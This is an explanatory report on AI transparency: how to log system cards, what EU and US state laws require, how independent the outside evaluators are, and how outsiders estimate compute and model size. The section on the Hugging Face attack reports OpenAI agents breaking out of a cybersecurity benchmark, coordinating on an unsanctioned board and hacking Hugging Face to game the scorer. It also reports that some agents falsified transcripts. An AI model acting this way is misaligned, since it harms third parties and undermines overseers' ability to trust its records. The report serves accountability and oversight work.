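The AI Agent Index found no public information for 227 of its 1,350 fields (17%), but that figure makes disclosure look better than it is on safety, where it matters most. The total includes basic fields such as the agent's name and website. Of the 240 fields on safety, 135 (56%) had no public information, compared with 8% of the rest. The researchers tried to annotate only the agents, not the models underneath, so a company that relies on its model supplier's system card can have many gaps. They also excluded agents built for a single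 domain, such as legal analysis, so the law partner can't assume that the results apply to specialist legal products.

Whoever keeps the log should write its denominator, the set of releases it counts, at the top of the sheet. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) is a good example. It audits 62 systems, states that it chose them rather than sampling them, lists known omissions, and presents its percentages as describing only its own record. Giving every size and variant its own row and marking the flagship lets the organisation count either all variants or only flagships.

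### Late and missing system cards

The late safety results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing system card for GPT-4.1 in 2025 caused a dispute over whether the companies had broken a promise. Google had committed to the White House to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases". Transformer notes that some people argued the commitment didn't require a report on the day of release. Someone keeping a log can record the disclosures without settling this dispute, by entering a lag of some weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro and "None found", with the date of the last search, for GPT-4.1.

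Average lags are misleading when some cards are never published, because the average leaves those releases out. Suppose a developer releases five models, publishes cards for four of them after 0, 0, 3 and 21 days, and never publishes a card for the fifth. The average lag is six days, but it would have been one day if the developer had also never published the card that took 21. The share of releases with a card on launch day and the share with one within 30 days avoid this problem because they count every release.

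Late and missing safety results still seem to be common in China. In the SemiAnalysis count, 22 of the 31 releases with a safety result had none available by launch, but the count combines more than five years of releases and doesn't show whether the timing has improved. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* describes how DeepSeek released its V3.2 model without making clear whether it had done any safety testing. The concern is that a developer can't take back open weights if a later test finds a dangerous ability.

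The evidence for American developers in 2026 is more encouraging but thin. Thezvi reviewed the GPT-5.5 system card the week after the announcement, so any delay in publishing the card was short, and he describes Anthropic as publishing a very long card with every release. Campsie and colleagues write that most models come with some combination of benchmark results, safety evaluations, system cards and technical reports. That allows for exceptions, and we can't infer from a few well-known flagships what happens with smaller models or minor updates. GPT-4.1 was arguably one of these less prominent releases. A public body could answer the question at fairly low cost by logging every American release for a year.

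### Longer documents and other new disclosures

Some developers publish much more on certain subjects than the decline in index scores suggests. Anthropic's system cards are so long that thezvi calls them "giant doorstops". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company's August risk report covered an unreleased model. Anthropic has also published its analysis of a million conversations. Staufer and colleagues found information on all eight safety fields for only one of the 30 agents, Claude Code.

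Incident reports have also increased, but mostly through outsiders' work. The AI Incident Database, whose editors review submitted cases of harm or near-harm, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026). The rise could come from more harm, more use or more press attention, and it doesn't show that developers have become more open. Nor does a listed incident necessarily mean that a supplier is less transparent. Claude Code has the fullest safety documentation in the index, and its entry lists one incident.

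Page counts are a poor measure of disclosure. Thezvi found the GPT-5.5 card "stingy" next to Anthropic's, and judged that its tests might well miss a new danger. His complaint is about the tests, and a longer card doesn't guarantee better ones. In the much longer material on Opus 4.6, he found that Anthropic could no longer use its normal tests to rule out a higher risk level for autonomous research, and had relied on a survey of its employees instead. It is good that Anthropic disclosed this, but a page about a staff survey adds as much to the page count as a page of results that outsiders can reproduce.

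Long documents can also keep covering the same subjects. *ES-Trace* found that the model cards concentrated on five of its 20 aspects and largely neglected six, most of them social or about labour. OpenAI's 98 pages on GPT-4 disclosed nothing about the contents of the training set. A single line with a FLOP figure would fill one of the most common gaps. Rather than counting pages, the log can count the fields coded "Full" or "Partial" and list the facts that a new card adds or drops compared with its predecessor.

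A log with one row per release will miss documents that aren't tied to a release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that system cards may leave out how a developer uses its models internally, for example in its own research. It suggests a separate report every few months as one solution. The organisation can list risk reports, usage studies and incident reports on a second sheet, with a column for the models each one covers.

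### A worked row: GPT-6 Astra

The entries below come from a first pass through outside testers' reports and coverage of the release. Fields that depend on OpenAI's system card stay marked "Not checked" until somebody reads it, which is the next step.

| Field | Entry | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | 3 September 2026, to selected organisations first; date of general access still to confirm | Partial |
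| System card date and lag | No date entered, so no lag | Not checked |
| Parameters | – | Not checked |
| Training compute | – | Not checked |
| Data summary | – | Not checked |
| Test methods and code | ARC Prize has published its code for ARC-AGI-3; outsiders can't reproduce the ExploitBench score | Partial |
| Outside evaluators | ARC Prize, with scores in two harnesses | Full |
| | UK AI Security Institute, with results from simulated cyberattacks by a pre-release version | Partial |
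| Known limitations | OpenAI's own list still to read; the institute saw unrequested attacks in 29.2% of runs | Not checked |
| Change log | – | Not checked |
| Later edits | No copy from release day; the English and Japanese announcements differ on who set the human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 | Not checked |

Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a public tracker that compares what developers disclose, includes Astra and OpenAI models back to o3. It is useful for finding documents and seeing what other readers noticed. Astra's presence in the tracker suggests that a card exists but doesn't show its date, so the lag entry stays blank.

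A guess that OpenAI hasn't disclosed Astra's parameter count doesn't belong in the row, even though most people who follow the industry would make it. *ES-Trace* gives the guess some support, since it found that disclosure varied mainly between model families and much less within them. But the log is meant to record changes in disclosure, and if OpenAI did publish the figure this time, a row filled in by guessing would miss the change.

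The institute's result needs its note about the pre-release version, because customers use a different configuration. Gray Swan's reward-hacking result for GPT-6.2 Astra belongs in a separate row, because that is a later model with a similar name.

Unchecked fields also affect any summary of the log. If $d$ of $n$ releases had a system card by launch, and nobody has checked another $u$, the true share lies between

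$$\frac{d}{n}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{d+u}{n}$$

Of the 12 releases, seven had a card by launch and two haven't been checked, so the share with a card by launch is between 58% and 75%. Somebody has to check those two rows before the partner can know whether a supplier has improved on last year's 65%.

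## What laws and outside evaluators bring to light

Most entries in a release log depend on what developers choose to publish. Laws in the EU and California now require developers to disclose some of this information, and similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois in January 2027. But the most sensitive information goes to regulators, and the public rarely sees it. Outside evaluators can see more, including how unreleased models reason and behave, but the developer chooses the evaluators and can usually keep some of their findings out of their reports.

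### What four laws require

| Law | In force | Developers publish | Authorities receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (rules for general-purpose models) | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | Summary of the training data | Technical documentation, on request; for the largest models, also risk reports and serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Safety framework; transparency report for each new frontier model | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use; critical safety incidents |
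| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Safety framework; transparency reports | Critical safety incidents; disclosure statement |
| Illinois' SB 315 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | Safety framework; transparency reports; information on audit results | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use; critical safety incidents; disclosure statement |

#### Training data in the EU

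The EU requires developers of general-purpose models to publish only a summary of their training data, following a template from the European Commission. Developers must also keep technical documentation that the Commission's AI Office and national authorities can request, and give a smaller set of facts to companies that build the model into their own products. A voluntary Code of Practice includes a form for this documentation, which covers parameter count and training compute. Frontier developers rarely publish these figures, and the Code encourages but does not require them to make their answers public.

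A law office that only uses a model has no right to see the form, but a company that builds a contract-review tool on that model is entitled to some of the information. The law partner could therefore ask her software supplier what it received.

The first developers to publish proper data summaries were mostly lesser-known ones. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) describe grading five published summaries. Four passed, including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and for Apertus, a Swiss model that got top marks throughout. Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. As of March 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summary that followed the template, although some companies had included a paragraph or two about training data in other documents.

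The five summaries show that a small team can do the work, which weakens any complaint that the summary is too burdensome. They are much weaker evidence against the argument about trade secrets, because the developers of Apertus publish their training data anyway. Five summaries are also too few to show how well developers comply in general.

The legal timetable explains some of the missing summaries. The Commission could not enforce the rule until August 2026, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The later deadline doesn't cover newer models such as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. The March findings may be out of date, so a buyer should look for the summaries again.

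#### State laws in the US

The California Legislature's *SB 53* applies to developers that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, and a transparency report with each new frontier model. According to Latham & Watkins' *California assumes role as lead US regulator of AI*, the reports summarise the model's capabilities and intended uses, the results of risk assessments, and any third-party evaluations. If OpenAI released a frontier model today the way it released GPT-4.1, with no system card, it would probably break this law unless it published the same information elsewhere.

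California's Office of Emergency Services receives disclosures that developers don't have to publish, including incident reports and summaries of the risks from a developer's internal use of its own models. The law exempts both from public records requests. From 2027, the office must publish an annual report with anonymised incident totals. These could help an insurer estimate how common incidents are, but they won't show which developers had them. Developers may redact their public documents to protect trade secrets or security, though they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can.

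New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois has a similar law, but it is the first state to make large developers hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026, but the audits don't begin until 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Developers in Illinois will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency agency and its Attorney General (Illinois Senate GOP, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026), while California allows 15 days in most cases.

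LegiScan's *IL SB0315* notes that the Illinois law also has rules on publishing audit results. The results should be worth reading, but a compliance audit mainly checks whether the company followed the law and its own framework. It may not produce a new measurement of what the model can do.

Lawyers disagree about how well the state laws fit together. Davis Wright Tremaine sees a de facto national standard, while Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. The first description is probably more accurate for someone who only wants to read the documents, since a developer has little reason to write three different frameworks.

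The federal government is more secretive. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish its framework for vetting frontier models before their release, and that only a select group of companies would know the details.

Outsiders also have trouble telling which developers these laws cover. The EU's extra rules on systemic risk apply to models trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, four times the training compute of the largest PaLM model in 2022. California's threshold is 40 times that model's compute. The biggest developers' flagship models are almost certainly above both thresholds. But since few companies disclose their training compute, a smaller developer that publishes no framework may be breaking the law or not covered by it.

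### What investigators learned from the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which they must exploit a specified vulnerability in a program and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety non-profits, to investigate.

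Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. About 700 of them later took part in the attack.

The researchers could also read the agents' reasoning, which could not have appeared in Hugging Face's server logs. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the specified vulnerability. Within hours, the agents had figured out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them, so they looked for ways to fake the evidence. They seem to have attacked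 Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of an agent's actions, all small-scale as far as the researchers could tell. This matters to anyone who relies on transcripts to catch cheating on a benchmark, because the agents were trying to alter that evidence.

#### How access changed the findings

OpenAI had planned for the researchers to spend two days on site, but it invited them back twice, making six days in total, after they pointed out gaps in the data. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which the researchers had already seen.

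The additional data corrected some basic misunderstandings. The researchers had thought that "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages referred to a stage of a project. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent that had helped organise hundreds of others. A report based on the first two days would have been much less accurate, and outsiders could not have told.

Three people would each have to read about 200 transcripts a day to get through all 1,196 in two days, and many transcripts were millions of tokens long. The researchers therefore gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, even though about 5% of the agents in the attack were instances of that model. The model made errors that they didn't catch for some time, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them deliberately. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites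 this reliance on AI as a reason to doubt that the study was complete.

That criticism is fair about the analysis, because the researchers lacked the time to read the evidence closely. It is less fair about the data. The researchers traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them and concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

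#### What the investigation left out

Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions. They didn't investigate whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. The agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure was also out of scope.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has since made public a figure that bears on the first question. His office subpoenaed OpenAI in October and sued the company on 16 November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These are self-reported cases, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The count may still be more useful to an insurer than a detailed account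 of one attack, because premiums depend on how often such incidents happen.

California accuses OpenAI of unfair competition, creating a public nuisance, and misleading the public about safety. No court has ruled on the claims. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson replies that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also points to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since the attack.

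### Who controls what evaluators publish

In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said these evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence".

Later that month, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits the companies to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The one-page accord is voluntary, though President Trump has called it "morally binding". It doesn't specify how the reviews should work, so a company could arguably satisfy it with a narrow review by a firm it chose.

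In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking much more control than their pledges suggested. Two people familiar with the talks said that, as recently as 5 October, the companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. They worried that evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was for company employees to watch the evaluators work.

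Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that its standard practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

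These replies don't fully contradict the report. A contract that Reuters saw can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If the company also decides what counts as confidential, it can have a lot of influence over what the evaluator publishes, even without approving the text. More than 200 researchers, including AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had signed an open letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

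#### The contracts that followed

Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closest to the September pledges. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

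Anthropic plans three tiers of access for outside evaluators, with METR in the top one. In the lowest tier, evaluators do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, started in this tier. An "independent evaluation of Claude" could therefore come from a group that needed approval to publish its findings.

OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

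| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months; OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
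| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Critics argue that these terms fall well short of the "employee-like access" OpenAI had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale points out that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages. She also objects that Apollo must inform OpenAI before talking substantively with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

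The critics are right about the access, because an employee who could speak only to approved colleagues would struggle to find out what the company had overlooked. thezvi also notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones makes similar criticisms, though its parent company is suing OpenAI.

But the projects could still produce useful information. Apollo's team of six will publish two reports, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if it confirms the information independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose that and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions. A public body should look for these refusals when the reports come out.

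#### Whether evaluators can afford to criticise

Companies choose their evaluators and can stop inviting them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Wijk and colleagues were aware that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators after future incidents. They write that this influenced their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

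Some evaluators criticise developers anyway. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR the deepest access it had given any evaluator, so the public criticism evidently didn't end their relationship. METR may be unusual, since it is well known and doesn't depend on fees from developers. A smaller firm might be more cautious about criticising a paying client.

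Even an evaluator with good access can leave the public with little evidence. METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Readers can see its conclusion, but they can't check it because of Anthropic's redactions.

### Reading an outside evaluation report

Five questions help to show how much weight a report deserves:

| Question | What to look for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What access did the evaluators have? | Model versions, raw reasoning, internal data and conversations with staff | Wijk and colleagues read about 1,300 transcripts but couldn't query the main model involved |
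| How much time did they have? | Working days with full access, compared with what the task needed | SecureBio had four business days with GPT-6 Astra |
| Who paid? | Fees, free use of models and other business ties | METR took no fee from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation but used about $400,000 in free API credits |
| Who could redact? | Whether the developer can block findings or only remove confidential details | OpenAI had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol |
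| Does the report declare redactions? | A statement on whether any missing information affects the conclusions | The Hugging Face report has one on its first page |

Lack of time is often the main weakness of outside evaluations. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with Astra before release, but SecureBio received four and reduced the scope of its work to fit. SecureBio's disclosure, quoted by NPR, follows AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, which notes that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. A four-day evaluation that finds no problem should give a buyer little reassurance, but any problem it does find is no less real.

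Evaluators can have ties to AI developers beyond the fees they receive. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, and Accenture has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of its AI tools. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at AI companies. The field is so small that experts with no ties would be hard to find. A report that lists its authors' ties is usually a better sign than one that doesn't mention them.

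A statement about redactions is useful even though it depends on the evaluators' judgment of what matters. In the Hugging Face investigation, the private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the researchers marked the passages they had to paraphrase so readers can see where they are relying on a summary.

A report can also have no redactions and still rest on evidence that nobody outside the company can see, because the draft may have included little of that evidence to begin with. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic didn't ask METR to comment on any specific redactions. But Anthropic's report relied heavily on internal tests and a staff survey that it only summarised, and METR didn't review whether it was appropriate to leave out the details.

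The law partner can record the five answers in her log next to each evaluator's name, writing "None found" where a report doesn't address a question. She can then ask the evaluator directly, since its contract may let it describe the terms of its work even when it can't discuss the results. If her office hires an evaluator, it can settle these points before the work begins.

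## Estimating what developers do not publish

Some facts stay private even after a developer gives evaluators access. METR's staff at Anthropic, for instance, can't see the architecture of Anthropic's models. Outsiders therefore estimate size, training compute and cost from what they can observe, such as prices, response times and the power supply of data centres. The better estimates are accurate to within a factor of about three, which is enough to distinguish a huge training run from a modest one but often not enough to determine whether a legal threshold applies.

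### Two ways to estimate training compute

Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes two main methods. The first counts the arithmetic. A model does about two operations per parameter when it processes a token, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The total is therefore roughly

$$C\approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens, counting repeats. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes $6\times(4\times10^{11})\times(1.5\times10^{13})=3.6\times10^{25}$ FLOP. The formula gives $3.15\times10^{23}$ for GPT-3, about an eighth of the largest PaLM model's compute, which agrees with the figures published in 2022.

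Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, a design called a mixture of experts. For these models, $N$ is the number of active parameters. If the 400-billion-parameter model activates 40 billion per token, the estimate drops to $3.6\times10^{24}$, so an estimate based on a leaked total parameter count can be ten times too high.

The second method starts from the hardware:

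$$C\approx \text{chips}\times\text{peak speed}\times\text{utilisation}\times\text{seconds}$$

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training run achieves. It is below 100% because the chips spend some of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. A run on 100,000 chips, each with a peak of $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, at 40% utilisation for 90 days would use about $3.1\times10^{26}$ FLOP.

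Outsiders usually have to guess several of these inputs. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation at 30–50%. The other ranges below are invented but realistic.

| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 50,000 | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Utilisation | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Days | 60 | 90 | 120 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | $7.8\times10^{25}$ | $3.1\times10^{26}$ | $7.8\times10^{26}$ |

Varying utilisation alone moves the result only between $2.3$ and $3.9\times10^{26}$. Varying all three inputs together gives a tenfold range, which includes California's threshold of $10^{26}$. However, all three guesses are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a rough calculation narrows the range to $1.2$ to $4.9\times10^{26}$.

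The peak speed also depends on the precision of the arithmetic, which developers do not always report. Epoch AI cites MedBERT, whose developers reported training for one week on one chip but did not state the precision. The missing precision alone could change the estimate by a factor of four.

Epoch AI prefers counting operations when it has enough information, because that method doesn't require a guess about utilisation. When both methods are possible, it is worth using one to check the other. If the two examples above described the same model, their estimates would differ by a factor of almost nine, and closing the gap would require 130 trillion training tokens. The mismatch would mean that either an input was wrong or the chips spent part of the 90 days on something else. The formula $6ND$ also leaves out some of the compute used in reinforcement learning, where a model generates many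 attempts at each task.

Meta, for example, disclosed that Llama 4 took 7.38 million H100 hours to train. At $10^{15}$ FLOP per second and 30–50% utilisation, that comes to between $0.8$ and $1.3\times10^{25}$ FLOP, a range that includes the EU's threshold for systemic risk of $10^{25}$. But Meta's model card divides the hours between two models, with 5 million for Scout and 2.38 million for Maverick. That is at most $0.9\times10^{25}$ FLOP for Scout and $0.4\times10^{25}$ for Maverick. On these assumptions, both models are below the threshold, although the total for the family might not be.

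Old assumptions also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI found that, in the models it tracks, chip speed grew about 1.4-fold a year, the number of chips 1.7-fold and training time 1.5-fold. An analyst who reuses last year's inputs will probably underestimate training compute by a factor of three or four.

Epoch AI labels each model in its database by how far off its estimates could be. The 90% interval is a factor of 3 either way for "Confident", 10 for "Likely" and 31 for "Speculative". GPT-4 is labelled "Speculative" because its estimate relies on second-hand reports. If $3.1\times10^{26}$ were a speculative estimate, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from $10^{25}$ to nearly $10^{28}$. It is best to quote the label with any figure from the database, but the label describes the least certain of three values (compute, parameters and dataset size), so the compute figure may be more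 certain than the label suggests.

### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

When a developer discloses almost nothing, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose training compute is known. It then reads off the compute that matches the model's score on each curve. Using many benchmarks makes the estimate steadier, and Epoch AI checks it by leaving some results out. It also tries to compare models of similar efficiency, so for leading language models from 2024, it used only models about as efficient as the Llama 3 family or better.

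Compute estimates derived from benchmark scores can't help explain those scores. Suppose a developer has unusually good training data, and its model scores as well as others trained with five times the compute. The method will estimate the model's compute at five times the true figure. On a chart of scores against compute, the model will then fall on the curve, and a reader may conclude that compute explains its score and that data hardly matters. The same would happen if a developer trained its model on the test questions. Epoch AI tells users to leave such estimates out of any analysis of benchmarks and compute, and its database has a field for the estimation method so that users can filter them out.

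### Price and speed as clues to model size

To produce each token, the chips have to read the model's active parameters from memory, so a smaller model is usually faster and cheaper to run. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, used speed and price to estimate the size of GPT-4o. OpenAI served it at 100–150 tokens per second for $10 per million output tokens, while GPT-4 Turbo ran at about 55 tokens per second at most and cost $30. Erdil compared these figures with estimates of what it would cost to run GPT-4 at different scales on rented chips. He concluded that GPT-4o was about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or 200 billion parameters, and warned that this "could easily be off by a factor of 2".

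Even that warning may be too mild, because Erdil assumed that GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters, a figure OpenAI left out of its report. He also had to guess OpenAI's profit margin.

Companies now sell the same model at several speeds, which makes this method harder to use. According to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a page in a software directory, OpenAI charges half the standard price for batch jobs, twice for fast mode and three times for Ultrafast mode, which will rise to six times in March 2027. At the standard $40 per million output tokens, the same model costs from $20 to $120. Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi* reports that Ultrafast produces tokens up to 4.5 times as fast as the standard speed. It also reports that Astra's standard price is 20% lower than the previous version's, but neither difference shows that the model got smaller.

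Large price gaps between one company's standard-tier models are better evidence of a difference in size than small gaps, since a 20% difference could have many other causes. *GPT 4.5* lists GPT-4.5 at ten times GPT-4o's price per output token and suggests that this probably reflects GPT-4.5's size.

Response times can also reveal something about a model's design. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* summarizes an experiment in which GPT-5.6 Sol's delay before its first token grew with the square of the prompt's length, while Claude Opus 5's grew almost in proportion to it. The traditional design produces quadratic growth because the model compares every token with all the earlier ones. Epoch AI notes that many open model families have moved to designs that need less computation, so Anthropic may have done something similar, although the Opus measurements were noisy.

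### Using a model's memory to estimate its size

A model can solve a mathematics problem by reasoning, but to know when a minor university was founded, it has to have stored the fact in its parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses this to estimate a model's size from its accuracy on a test of obscure facts. Across 93 open-weight models of known size, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, which gives an estimate of 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

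The interval is so wide because small differences in accuracy correspond to large differences in estimated size. Accuracy rises 16 points for each tenfold increase in size, so an error of five points doubles or halves the estimate. Only two of the open-weight models are large enough to help fit the line above a trillion parameters.

The scoring rules affect the estimate just as much. An earlier version of Li's paper put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence re-ran his code and found that it raised negative scores to zero, contrary to the paper's description. This inflated the scores of small models, which guess wrongly more often, and so made the size estimates for frontier models far too high. They also found that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems reduced the estimate to about 1.5 trillion. They regard the change as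 evidence of problems with the method and don't claim to have found the model's true size. Li has since dropped the penalty for wrong answers and removed 89 faulty questions, which gives the current estimate of 4.7 trillion.

On this test, a model that declines to answer also looks like one that doesn't know the answer. Without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 is estimated to have about 1.3 trillion parameters and Opus 4.8 to have 236 billion. Li attributes the drop to the newer model's tendency to decline questions and treats the estimates for such models as lower bounds.

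Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, estimates only lower bounds on models' parameter counts. He gives models fragments of 37 famous texts, such as *Alice in Wonderland*, and measures how often they correctly predict the next word. His bounds were correct for all 16 mixture-of-experts models with known sizes, but some were very loose, and one model with a trillion parameters got a bound of 111 billion. GPT-5.4 also got 111 billion and Claude Opus 4.6 got 433 billion, but because these are only lower bounds, they don't show that Opus is larger.

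The same kind of test can hint at whether a new version comes from a new training run. Li looked at obscure questions that two models both answered wrongly. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro gave the same wrong answer 56% of the time, which suggests that they share a base model. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 did so less than 10% of the time, much like models from different companies. The counts are small and OpenAI hasn't confirmed the result, so it justifies asking the supplier but doesn't settle the question.

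A law partner can ignore parameter counts because she can see a model's price and speed for herself. Parameter counts matter more to a research group that wants to know whether a model improved because of better methods or because it got bigger. The group should still state how it made each estimate and give its range, and avoid comparing estimates made in different ways.

### What a training run costs

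Multiplying chip hours by a rental price gives a rough cost. The run with 100,000 chips for 90 days uses 216 million chip hours, which would cost about $650 million at $3 an hour, the rate Erdil assumed for an Nvidia H200. A developer that owns its chips may pay less, since rental prices include the provider's profit.

The final training run often uses a small part of a developer's total compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for experiments rather than for final training runs or serving customers. Company-wide spending is a better guide to how much a developer invests than the cost of a final run. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But this total includes the cost of serving customers, so it doesn't show how much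 went into any one model.

### What data centres reveal

Large data centres are hard to hide. Satellite images show when a company puts up buildings and how much cooling equipment it installs, which indicates roughly how much heat the chips will produce. Building and environmental permits may list backup generators or gas turbines. Grid operators and utilities sometimes publish the size of a connection. Outsiders can use each of these clues to estimate the site's electrical power, and from that, how many chips the site could run.

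Epoch AI's formula for the power draw of a training cluster makes the link:

$$P=\text{chips}\times\text{power per chip}\times 1.82\times 1.08$$

The factor 1.82 covers the rest of the server, and 1.08 covers cooling and other losses in an efficient modern facility. For 100,000 H100 chips at 700 watts each, $P$ is about 138 megawatts. Conversely, a site with a permit for 138 megawatts could run up to 100,000 of these chips.

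This calculation depends heavily on the type of chip, because counting chips alone can miss much of the growth in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that in the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips rose by about 65% in number but doubled in computing power, because customers moved to faster chips.

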